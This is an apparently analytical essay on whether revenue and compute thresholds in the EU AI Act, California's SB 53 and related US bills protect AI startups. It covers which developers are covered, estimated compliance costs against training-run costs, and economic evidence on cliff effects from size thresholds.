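ACT is right that the Omnibus gave these providers nothing, but few of its members are likely to be among them. A company that builds an app on another company's model is not the model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Small companies that build on existing models depend on documentation from the model's provider, and exempting small providers from supplying it would leave some of these companies with less information.

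### A startup with 100 staff

Suppose a European startup has 100 staff, €20 million in turnover and no corporate shareholder. It trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $42 million at the $2 per H100-hour used earlier. It signs the Code, does not contest the presumption, and offers the model in Europe and California.

The startup has no duties under California's SB 53 because it used fewer than 10^26 operations to train its model. The last column of the table shows what SB 53 would require if the startup had used 2 × 10^26 operations. Its EU duties would be the same at either level.

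| Duty in the EU | What is easier because the startup is small | SB 53, at 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission within two weeks | Nothing | No equivalent |
| Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Nothing | Publish basic facts about the model |
| Adopt a safety framework and give it to the AI Office | Simpler assignment of responsibilities | Not required below $500 million in revenue |
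| Test the model and arrange outside testing | The AI Office may help | Not required |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report by release, and normally update it every six months | Less detail | Risk summary not required below $500 million |
| Protect the model against theft | Nothing | Not required |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
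| Maximum fine | Nothing: €15 million | No civil penalty below $500 million |

SB 53's bans on false statements and on retaliation against safety staff would apply too.

The EU duties can begin before a startup has trained its model or earned anything from it. The Code requires a signatory to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. If a startup learns in January that its planned run will pass 10^25 operations, it may need a finished framework by mid-February.

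If someone stole the startup's model weights, the EU rules would normally require it to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning about the theft. SB 53 would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury, even if the startup had used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model.

If the startup grew to 800 staff and €200 million in turnover, it would be too large to count even as a small mid-cap. In the EU it would have to write a full Model Report, assign risk oversight to a committee or similar body, and set up an internal audit function. These changes would cost money, but it would already have a framework, outside testing and a system for reporting incidents. Its maximum fine would still be €15 million. In California, with the larger model, it would stay in the lower tier until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, and would then need a framework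 for the first time.

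## Which developers each rule covers

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and private companies rarely publish their revenue, so applying these rules to real companies means relying on outside estimates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public list of the largest models. It calculates training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. If a developer has disclosed none of this, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

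### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations from 12 developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, Aramco and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai. Epoch found another 22 models that it could not confidently place below that threshold.

Epoch gives a numerical estimate of training compute above 10^26 operations for only two of the 33 models. It puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, which it rates as high-precision, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which it calls speculative. It gives no figure for several other large models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

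Accounts disagree about whether any model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, no model had crossed that threshold, which was several orders of magnitude above training runs at the time. In October, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts counted a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

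The data support Singer and Phillips-Robins. xAI released Grok-3 seven months before the signing, and the model would fall below the threshold only if Epoch's estimate were more than four times too high. Epoch also lists about 30 models within a factor of ten of the threshold, so the threshold can't have been several orders of magnitude away. Brookings' own count of five to eight companies under the law is hard to reconcile with its claim, because the law covers a company with no frontier model only if it has begun to train one.

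The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) still counted "only a handful" of models above 10^26. The true number may be higher, because the leading laboratories no longer disclose their compute. Sacks's figure of 10^27 for the leading models would put them above any training run on the public record.

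Forecasts show rapid growth in the number of models above compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated past trends to about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low scenario, in which investment stalls, has about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. Its high scenario has about 80 and 528. A separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), gives a range of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25 FLOP.

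Both forecasts count only notable, publicly known models. Epoch also counts training runs, so DeepSeek's R1 and the V3 model it was built from count as one. The state laws require a new report for each substantially modified frontier model, so there could be many more reports than forecast models.

A "handful" in July 2026 is closer to Epoch's low scenario than to its median, perhaps partly because developers have become less keen on huge training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't judged much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Other laboratories had put much of their compute into experiments with better training methods.

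### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has the full duties under every rule, although the evidence on its compute is indirect. Epoch AI's highest figure for an OpenAI model is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, for GPT-4.5, inferred from benchmark scores. But Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculations, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours, so it would be surprising if OpenAI had never trained a model above the threshold.

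OpenAI's spending also puts it in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, which starts at $10 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. According to Epoch, about half of its 2025 compute went to research and training, and the rest to running models for customers. That implies OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for development in 2025 and, at the same split, would spend $25 billion in 2026. Its sales over the period are also far above the $5 billion the tier requires.

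A lab can move through the tiers quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

xAI's position depends less on its own accounts, because it is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and Epoch calls it SpaceXAI. SB 53 adds in the revenue of affiliates, so SpaceX's billions of dollars a year from launches and satellite internet put xAI in the upper tier even if it sold no AI at all. This was probably true before the two companies combined, since Musk controlled both.

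Anthropic's June framework counts only AI revenue, so SpaceX's rocket revenue would be excluded. SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and it is arguable whether that income is AI revenue. But SpaceX would probably meet the spending condition either way. At $2 per chip-hour, a year's use of the 615,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to SpaceXAI would cost $10.8 billion. Even if most of that went to serving customers, more than $1 billion would be left for research.

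Both companies would also have met SB 1047's test. At $2 per H100-hour, Grok-3 cost about $640 million to train, far above the bill's $100 million minimum. Some older models passed that minimum but fell below the bill's compute threshold. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch puts the last two at or below 5 × 10^25 operations, so SB 1047 would not have covered them.

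### Laboratories with more funding than sales

The startup Thinking Machines announced in July 2025 that it had raised $2 billion, enough to pay for 14 training runs of 10^26 operations at $2 per H100-hour. It released its first product, a service for fine-tuning models, in October 2025, so its 2025 sales are very unlikely to have exceeded $500 million. It therefore has at most the basic duties under SB 53 in 2026.

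Whether Thinking Machines has any duties depends on the compute behind its own model, Inkling, released in July 2026, and there is no public estimate of that figure. According to Fortune (2026), the company generated some of Inkling's early post-training data with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The compute that went into K2.5 does not count toward Inkling's total.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a purer example. It said at launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A company that keeps to this plan has no revenue until it finishes the most powerful model it intends to build, so it would stay in the bottom tier of both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, like the hypothetical Firm A.

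### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Moonshot is no longer small financially. It raised $3.5 billion in July at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. By October it was valued at about $50 billion and was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026).

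Sacra's *Moonshot AI* estimates that the company's annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June and $1 billion in August. Even without further growth, sales from April to December would total about $500 million. Moonshot could therefore pass SB 53's revenue threshold in 2026 and become "large" on 1 January 2027, if it has trained a frontier model.

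Moonshot has not published K3's training compute, but it can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by Diogenes, reports that 104.2 billion of them are active for any one token. At that rate, pre-training would reach 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after 160 trillion.

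DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek pre-trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. With a similar amount of data, pre-training K3 would have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold and well below the American one. Later stages of training add an unknown amount of compute, so K3 could still be a frontier model under the American threshold, but only with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

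DeepSeek-V4-Pro is almost exactly on the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. It has 49 billion active parameters, so the same calculation gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training. The remaining 3% would cost about $400,000 at $2 per H100-hour. DeepSeek spent roughly $294,000 on the reinforcement-learning stage of R1, its earlier reasoning model, and V4's post-training is more elaborate because DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each field and then combined them. V4-Pro has therefore probably passed the threshold, but the rule of six is not accurate to within 3%, and it's unclear how much of the specialists' training should count.

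DeepSeek's V4-Pro is clearly below the American threshold. DeepSeek judges that the model trails the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning tests. The company was worth around $74 billion in September 2026, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

### Mistral

The French developer Mistral is covered in Europe but, based on public estimates, not anywhere in the United States. Epoch estimates, with low precision, that training Mistral Large 2 (2024) took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That training would cost about $29 million at $2 per H100-hour. Mistral could try to contest the EU's presumption that the model poses systemic risk, because it is so far behind the leading models.

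Mistral would need a training run about five times as large to have any duties under the state laws. Epoch's list ends in mid-2025, so Mistral may have done one since then. If Mistral counts as small in the EU, the only relief it gets for a model like this one is the Code of Practice's easier terms.

### The developers compared

In the table, "covered lightly" means that a developer has only the basic duties for its class or gets easier terms because it is small. "Estimate" marks an answer that depends on estimated compute. SB 1047 was vetoed, so its column shows what it would have done. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

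| Developer and model | Training compute | SB 1047's test | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current models | Above 10^26 (estimate) | Covered (estimate) | Covered, upper tier (estimate) | Covered, top tier (estimate) | Covered |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | Covered (estimate) | Covered, upper tier, through SpaceX's revenue | Covered, probably top tier | Covered |
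| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown, at most covered lightly in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Unpublished, probably between 10^25 and 10^26 | Unknown, probably not covered | Unknown, probably not covered | Unknown, probably not covered | Unknown, probably covered |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | About 10^25 (estimate) | Not covered (estimate) | Not covered (estimate) | Not covered (estimate) | Unknown, on the threshold |
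| Mistral, Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | Not covered (estimate) | Not covered (estimate) | Not covered (estimate) | Covered (estimate), lightly if Mistral is small enough |

### Foreign developers and downloadable weights

Being based in Beijing does not exempt a developer. Baker Botts notes in *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* that SB 53 is not limited to companies in California, and expects the state to apply it to anyone selling AI products there. Crowell & Moring reads all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. Under that reading, if K3 was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Moonshot would owe California the same report as an American company.

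That duty would be hard to enforce against Moonshot. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and a court judgment would be worth little unless the state could find Moonshot assets to collect. Moonshot recently moved its legal home from offshore to mainland China, as Chinese regulators required for its listing. A White House official has also accused it of training K3 on Nvidia chips that American export controls restrict, which gives it a good reason not to tell an American regulator how many chips it used and for how long.

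Commercial ties give the states more leverage. According to China Money Network, Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to have them host its model and share the revenue. Such a deal would give Moonshot income in the United States, which a court could order the cloud companies to hand over. Moonshot would also have a reason to comply, since a large American company is unlikely to want a partner that ignores state law. Hosting a model doesn't make a cloud company its developer, though, so the duties would remain Moonshot's.

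Downloadable weights create a problem even if the developer cooperates. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, as it had promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) at the model's launch, and anyone can now copy the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. The state laws place all their duties on the developer, and a company that only downloads a model has none.

This weakens the incident rules most. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and Illinois gives them 72 hours after they learn enough to believe that one has happened. If an accident happens on a server that Moonshot doesn't know about, there may be nobody who has to report it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend a model could stop American companies from offering K3, but it would not remove the copies that people already have.

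American firms already use these models. Fortune reports that the coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi K2.6 some of its simpler work.

The question is more pressing in Europe, where Epoch lists Chinese models from ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If these companies offer such models in the EU, they must appoint a representative there. The Commission can fine them or order a model off the market. For an open-weight model, such an order would work against companies selling access, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone running a downloaded copy.

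### How many firms the carve-outs release

The revenue threshold in the state laws doesn't exempt any developer publicly estimated to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations today. The evidence of a frontier model is strongest for OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and all three have revenue far above $500 million when affiliates are included. Brookings' estimate of five to eight companies in the upper tier also includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would exceed the threshold too.

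Without the revenue threshold, the upper tier would have the same five to eight companies plus any smaller frontier developers that nobody has identified. Plausible candidates are Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence, Moonshot and Reflection AI, a heavily funded American startup. Even if all four had trained a frontier model, the tier would have about a dozen companies. At current compute rental prices, SB 1047's cost condition would probably not exempt any developer either.

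Nearly all exempt developers are exempt because of the compute threshold. Revenue would matter more if the threshold were 10^25 operations. Of the 12 developers on Epoch's list, nine are large companies or have revenue well above $500 million when affiliates are included, and three are startups (Inflection, Mistral and Z.ai). Z.ai had only $106 million in revenue last year, according to Fortune (2026), although its market value at times exceeded $127 billion. The financial test in Anthropic's proposal, which starts at 10^25, therefore matters much more than the one in SB 53.

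The revenue threshold will exempt more companies as training runs of 10^26 operations become common. Epoch's median forecast is that more than 200 models will exceed that level by 2030, but only 11 models released that year will be within a factor of ten of the largest run. Most models that meet the legal definition of a frontier model would then be far behind the frontier, and many more of their developers could have revenue below $500 million.

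## Whether carve-outs protect challengers

Supporters of size carve-outs fear that a safety law could entrench the companies it regulates most heavily. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) raise this concern in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They expect high compliance costs to pull startups away from building products, leaving a more concentrated market with fewer choices for consumers.

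A carve-out helps challengers in this way only if four premises hold:

- Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they weigh more on small developers.
- The costs are large enough to affect a company that can afford a frontier training run.
- An exemption removes them in practice.
- The line doesn't itself hold companies back.

### Fixed costs

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for AI models comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. It covers the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act, the most demanding text then under negotiation. It assumes that a developer would add five people at San Francisco salaries for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 operations, and that testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute.

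The table sets these costs against the price of renting chips at the $2 per H100-hour used earlier, with a euro worth $1.15.

| Training compute | In-house testing | Outside testing | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 68% of $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 8% of $14 million |
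| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 1.2% of $139 million |

From 10^24 to 10^26 operations, compute rises a hundredfold, but the compliance bill rises only 1.7 times.

American companies had a similar experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and an outside auditor to check the assessment. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) cites industry figures that put the cost at about 0.5% of revenue for the average multibillion-dollar company and close to 3% for small ones. At those rates, a company with $4 billion in revenue pays $20 million and one with $100 million pays $3 million, so the cost grows with size, but much more slowly than revenue. The Government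 Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, also found that smaller companies bore proportionally higher costs.

Reviews of AI safety frameworks probably have large fixed costs too. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect reviewers' fees to rise with the time a review takes. But managers also have to negotiate terms, and lawyers have to decide what the reviewer may see. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so Homewood and colleagues think a review may be too expensive for smaller AI companies. They suggest a cheaper version in which the reviewer looks only at material such as public documents and organisation charts, and the company discloses publicly only that a review took place.

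The premise of largely fixed costs therefore looks sound, but it says nothing about how big the costs are.

### The cost beside a frontier training run

On The Future Society's figures, compliance would cost a frontier developer about 1% of what it pays to rent chips for one training run. The Future Society itself puts the share at 0.07%, because it compares the compliance cost with the €2 billion needed to buy the hardware and pay the staff for a year. A startup that rents its chips doesn't spend that much on one model, so the rental comparison is fairer to challengers.

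Critics of regulation have produced smaller estimates. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, had several language models read the RAISE bill of June 2025, which still required audits, and estimate the hours needed to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $148 an hour, a rate for cybersecurity consultants that Rinehart cites in another article, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $420,000, or at most 0.3% of a $139 million training run. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the wide range as a sign that the law's cost is unpredictable, but it may only show that language models are bad at estimating it.

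*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) covers a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden's order on AI. The Commerce Department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, objected that this estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that the cost would be between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even the upper guess is 0.6% of the cost of the same training run.

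These are rough estimates from people with a stake in the answer, and none is based on a company's actual spending under a state law. But The Future Society wanted more regulation and Rinehart wanted less, and both estimated costs that are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. Even if The Future Society's estimate were three times too low, compliance would still cost less than 4% of the chip rental. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international AI institutions, reaches the same conclusion with a simpler argument. A company's ability to cope with regulators should rise with its resources, and training a frontier model takes a lot of resources.

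The estimates could understate a challenger's costs. The Future Society counted only the work the law would add, assuming that every affected company already had a team trying to make its models misbehave. A startup without such a team would have to build one. The Future Society's testers also spend more than five months on a model trained with 10^26 operations, and a small laboratory with one product might suffer more from a late release than from the testers' salaries. But California's SB 53 requires no particular tests and no approval before release, so a developer there can decide how long to test.

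The cost of the annual audit in Illinois is the hardest to estimate. NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include large technology companies, testified against SB 315, arguing that frontier AI has no recognised audit standards or certified auditors and that investors would value companies less if they faced an unknown cost. The early years of Sarbanes-Oxley give this some support. According to Gao and colleagues, auditors with the right skills were scarce at first, and audit fees doubled in the first year for small companies that had to comply. NetChoice also warned that startups would suffer most, but the Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

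Compliance costs more relative to chip rental at lower levels of compute. At 10^25 operations, the European threshold, it costs about 8% of chip rental on The Future Society's figures. The European Commission estimates that such a training run costs more, tens of millions of euros, which would lower the share to perhaps 3% or 5%. That is still a noticeable expense for a startup. David Sacks's complaint that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers most therefore has some merit when a law has no financial test.

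### Startups that only fine-tune

Suppose a startup has raised $5 million and spends $200,000 on compute to fine-tune someone else's model for law firms. The work that The Future Society priced for a model of 10^24 operations would cost it about $950,000, which is about a fifth of the money it raised and nearly five times its compute budget. Many startups could not survive that expense, and most people picture this kind of company when they hear that regulation will crush small developers.

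The state laws normally don't impose this requirement on a challenger that hasn't trained a frontier model, and removing the $500 million threshold wouldn't change that.

*SB 53 FAQs*, an essay supporting an earlier draft of the bill, argues that early-stage startups can't afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The revenue threshold therefore helps only laboratories that can raise very large sums but do not yet have much revenue.

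The published estimates give little reason to think the upper tier's duties would decide whether those laboratories can compete. The revenue threshold could still matter slightly, because a young company's few safety specialists and senior managers may be harder to replace than its money.

### Demands from customers, investors and insurers

Even if a carve-out exempts a developer from a legal duty, others may ask it to do the same work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that users, investors and insurers all need a reliable way to check a developer's safety claims. They propose that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. Governments would also require their frontier suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. The paper counts a system as frontier if it is no more than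 a year behind the best, whatever its developer's revenue. If governments followed this advice, Company B, the startup with a frontier model and almost no revenue, would need an audit to sell to a public hospital, although neither California nor Illinois would require one.

The German AI Association (2026), which represents AI companies, complains that large customers also use contracts to shift their own obligations under the EU AI Act onto smaller providers that have no control over how the product is used. It wants the law to prevent this, arguing that the Act's relief for small firms would otherwise have no practical effect.

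Foreign laws may matter more than contracts. Every company in California's lower tier has trained a model, or begun to, with at least ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If it offers that model in the EU, it must meet the EU's full duties, and if it signs the Code of Practice, it must also write a safety framework for the AI Office. California's exemption then saves it from publishing a version of that framework and sending the state some summaries. *SB 53 FAQs* makes a similar point about state bills, which overlap enough that a company already complying with one has little left to do for the next.

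Sarbanes-Oxley offers a rough measure of how much an exemption can save. The US Government Accountability Office compared 96 companies and found that those with the full duties paid 19% more to comply than exempt ones, which implies that the exemption saves about a sixth of compliance costs. The saving may be smaller, since companies with full duties are generally larger and would pay more anyway. The sample was also too small and selective to generalize to all companies. However, two studies that Gao and colleagues cite found that exempt companies' share prices rose unusually when the regulator postponed their Section 404 duties again, so shareholders evidently valued the delay.

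An exempt developer can also negotiate with a customer over what safety work to provide, or turn the customer down, and nobody can fine it for falling short of its own framework. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues, before any American state required one, so some developers do this work voluntarily. Little evidence yet shows how often customers demand such work from small developers. If customers routinely do, a legal duty would add little to a challenger's costs, and the case for exempting it would be weaker.

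### Evidence from other size lines

The premise that a size threshold doesn't hold companies back is the one economists have studied most, though in other industries. They measure a threshold's cliff effect by how many firms bunch just below it, which shows how much those firms want to avoid the rule.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. In their model, better managers run larger firms, so without the laws the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases. The laws give a manager who would otherwise employ 52 people a reason to stop at 49. Using data on the population of French firms between 1995 and 2007, they estimated that the laws would have to cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour to produce the firm sizes they observed.

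An earlier version by Garicano and colleagues, which used data from 2002 to 2007, estimated the loss to the whole economy at below 1% of GDP if wages could fall freely and above 5% if they couldn't. Workers lost most and large firms lost something, while small firms were the main winners. So a size line can be good for small firms as a group and still discourage them from becoming large, which hinders new challengers.

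The American securities rules resemble AI law more closely, because they mainly concern disclosure and audits. From 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed Section 404 for companies whose "public float", the market value of shares not held by insiders, was below $75 million. Gao and colleagues tested whether companies stayed small to keep the exemption. They compared exempt companies with somewhat larger ones that had to comply, all worth less than $150 million, from June 2003 to the end of 2005. They made the same comparison for 1999 to 2001, before the act, to cancel out any lasting differences between the two groups.

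After the act, the exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in their second fiscal quarter, which ends on the day their float is measured. The evidence was weaker for companies far below the line, which had less reason to do these things. Companies that used these methods were more likely to remain below $75 million the next year. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were protecting shareholders from a wasteful rule or themselves from scrutiny, and they say the results don't show whether exempting small firms benefits society.

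In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost companies. They compared the number of companies just below each of three float thresholds with the pattern from before the rule existed. A company may, for example, borrow when it would rather issue shares so that it stays below a threshold, and what it gives up shows how much the rule would cost it. For companies near the thresholds, the cost was between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. The total for the median public company was 4.3%, or between 2.1% and 6.3% under other assumptions.

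Those costs had less effect on the market than many people supposed. Columbia Business School, where Ewens and Xiao teach, reports that regulation explains only about 7.3% of the fall in the number of companies going public, and that the growth of private funding probably matters more. Ewens expects companies to cross the thresholds eventually, because keeping the float down takes effort and they mainly want to grow. Dharmapala (2023) found even less avoidance, with modest bunching below $75 million that was mostly confined to 2003 to 2009 and almost absent from 2010 to 2015.

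### Whether frontier developers would stay below a line

A frontier developer approaching $500 million in revenue has much less reason to stop than a French manager with 49 employees. France's laws work like a tax on labour, so the cost grows as the firm hires. The upper tier's duties in California cost roughly the same whether a developer sells $510 million or $5 billion of services. The amount of sales worth giving up to avoid them is

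sales worth giving up = yearly cost of the extra duties ÷ profit on each extra dollar of sales

If the duties cost $1.6 million a year, as The Future Society's figure for 10^26 operations suggests, and a company makes 30 cents on each extra dollar of revenue, it gains by holding revenue to $500 million only if revenue would otherwise have been between $500 million and about $505 million. If the duties cost $10 million, that range extends to $533 million. A company with $1 billion in annualised revenue, Sacra's estimate for Moonshot AI in August 2026, takes in $33 million in 12 days.

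The securities studies support the same conclusion when their costs are converted to dollars. For a company worth $100 million, 1.2% to 1.8% of market value is $1.2 million to $1.8 million, close to The Future Society's estimate. For a laboratory worth $10 billion, $1.6 million is less than 0.02% of its value. If costs grew in proportion to value, 1.2% would be $120 million for that laboratory, which would be a serious reason to hold back, but no estimate of AI compliance costs comes near that amount.

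Compliance costs are mostly fixed, which weakens the case for a high revenue threshold. A $1.6 million bill takes 16% of a company's revenue at $10 million, 1.6% at $100 million and 0.3% at $500 million. A company that crosses a $500 million threshold therefore faces only a small jump in costs relative to its revenue, but the exemption also gives little help to companies with $300 million or $400 million in sales.

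Companies near a size threshold are more likely to shift the timing of news or sales than to slow their growth. Companies exempt under Sarbanes-Oxley released bad news before the date on which their size was measured. Similarly, an AI company with $495 million in sales could start a large contract in January instead of December, which would delay its upper-tier duties by a year at little cost.

The compute thresholds create a stronger cliff effect, because a developer decides how much compute to use and can stop just short. Suppose a European startup plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Cutting it to just under 10^25 would save about $1.4 million in chip rental and, unless the Commission designates the model anyway, about $1.1 million in compliance costs. The model would hardly be worse. In California, a startup has less reason to stay below 10^26 operations, since crossing that threshold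 brings only the basic duties until its revenue also passes $500 million. A company already above $500 million faces a larger jump, from no duties to all of them, with its first frontier training run.

The EU's size classes also have a cliff effect. A burst of hiring can push a startup over the SME line before it has the staff to comply, as the German AI Association says. The association says one funding round can do the same, but a round alone usually can't, because investors' money doesn't count as turnover. The relief for small mid-caps, which the association supported, has since reduced the cliff effect.

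None of this can be tested on frontier developers yet. The French and American studies relied on large numbers of firms. Perhaps five to eight companies are in the upper tier of the state laws, and no known frontier developer is just below it. The bunching method also doesn't work for new rules, as Columbia Business School notes. With so few firms, one laboratory's decision to hold back could affect competition more than any average effect, and no statistical study would detect it.

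### Startups, investors and economists

a16z has the clearest commercial interest in exemptions, because it invests in AI startups. It led the $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines, one of the few companies that the $500 million line might actually help. A revenue test suits such an investor well, since its startups may spend heavily for years before they have much to sell. That doesn't make the argument wrong. A company with $2 billion in the bank has bills for chips and staff to pay, and it has no customers yet to share the cost of compliance.

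However, a16z would rather regulate how AI is used than how it is developed, which would make size carve-outs unnecessary. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that rules on building models burden startups without changing whether a criminal is liable for using AI to commit fraud. The firm's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* adds that audits, impact assessments and disclosures take money and staff time that startups lack and their rivals often have. Its *What Counts as an AI Startup?* warns that a size test fails the fastest-growing startups, which could soon have the same duties as the largest technology companies.

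This is a good argument about fraud, where the police can catch the criminal and the courts can compensate the victim. It is much weaker for the catastrophes that frontier laws address. At the town hall meeting that Transformer covered, Ari Kagan, of one of the groups that sponsored SB 1047, replied that terrorism is already illegal, and that this will not stop a terrorist with a powerful model. Even a16z doesn't reject every duty on developers. Its proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, includes a national standard for model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks.

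Anthropic supports exemptions for smaller developers, though it is too large to qualify for them. In its endorsement of SB 53, it wrote that the duties would formalise what it and other leading laboratories already do, and that small companies shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when a law requires one, and it gains if large rivals can no longer save money by cutting back on safety. Exempting startups doesn't serve that interest and may even help future competitors, but it makes the law easier to pass and harder to attack as a way of shutting rivals out.

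Anthropic also argued that without the law, competition could push laboratories to weaken their safety programmes. An exempt startup with a frontier model could put the same pressure on them. The exemption is easy to defend while no such startup is close to the leaders, but harder to defend if carve-outs produce real challengers.

Economists who object to any size threshold usually have no commercial interest to protect. *More on SB 53* gives their general argument that companies doing the same regulated work should face the same costs, because otherwise the law favours some producers for reasons unrelated to how well they do the work. The essay accepts that the carve-out may stop SB 53 from shielding the leading laboratories from competition, and that it could encourage new companies to attempt very large training runs. But it expects size thresholds in general to reduce the number of challengers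 that grow large enough to compete with the leaders.

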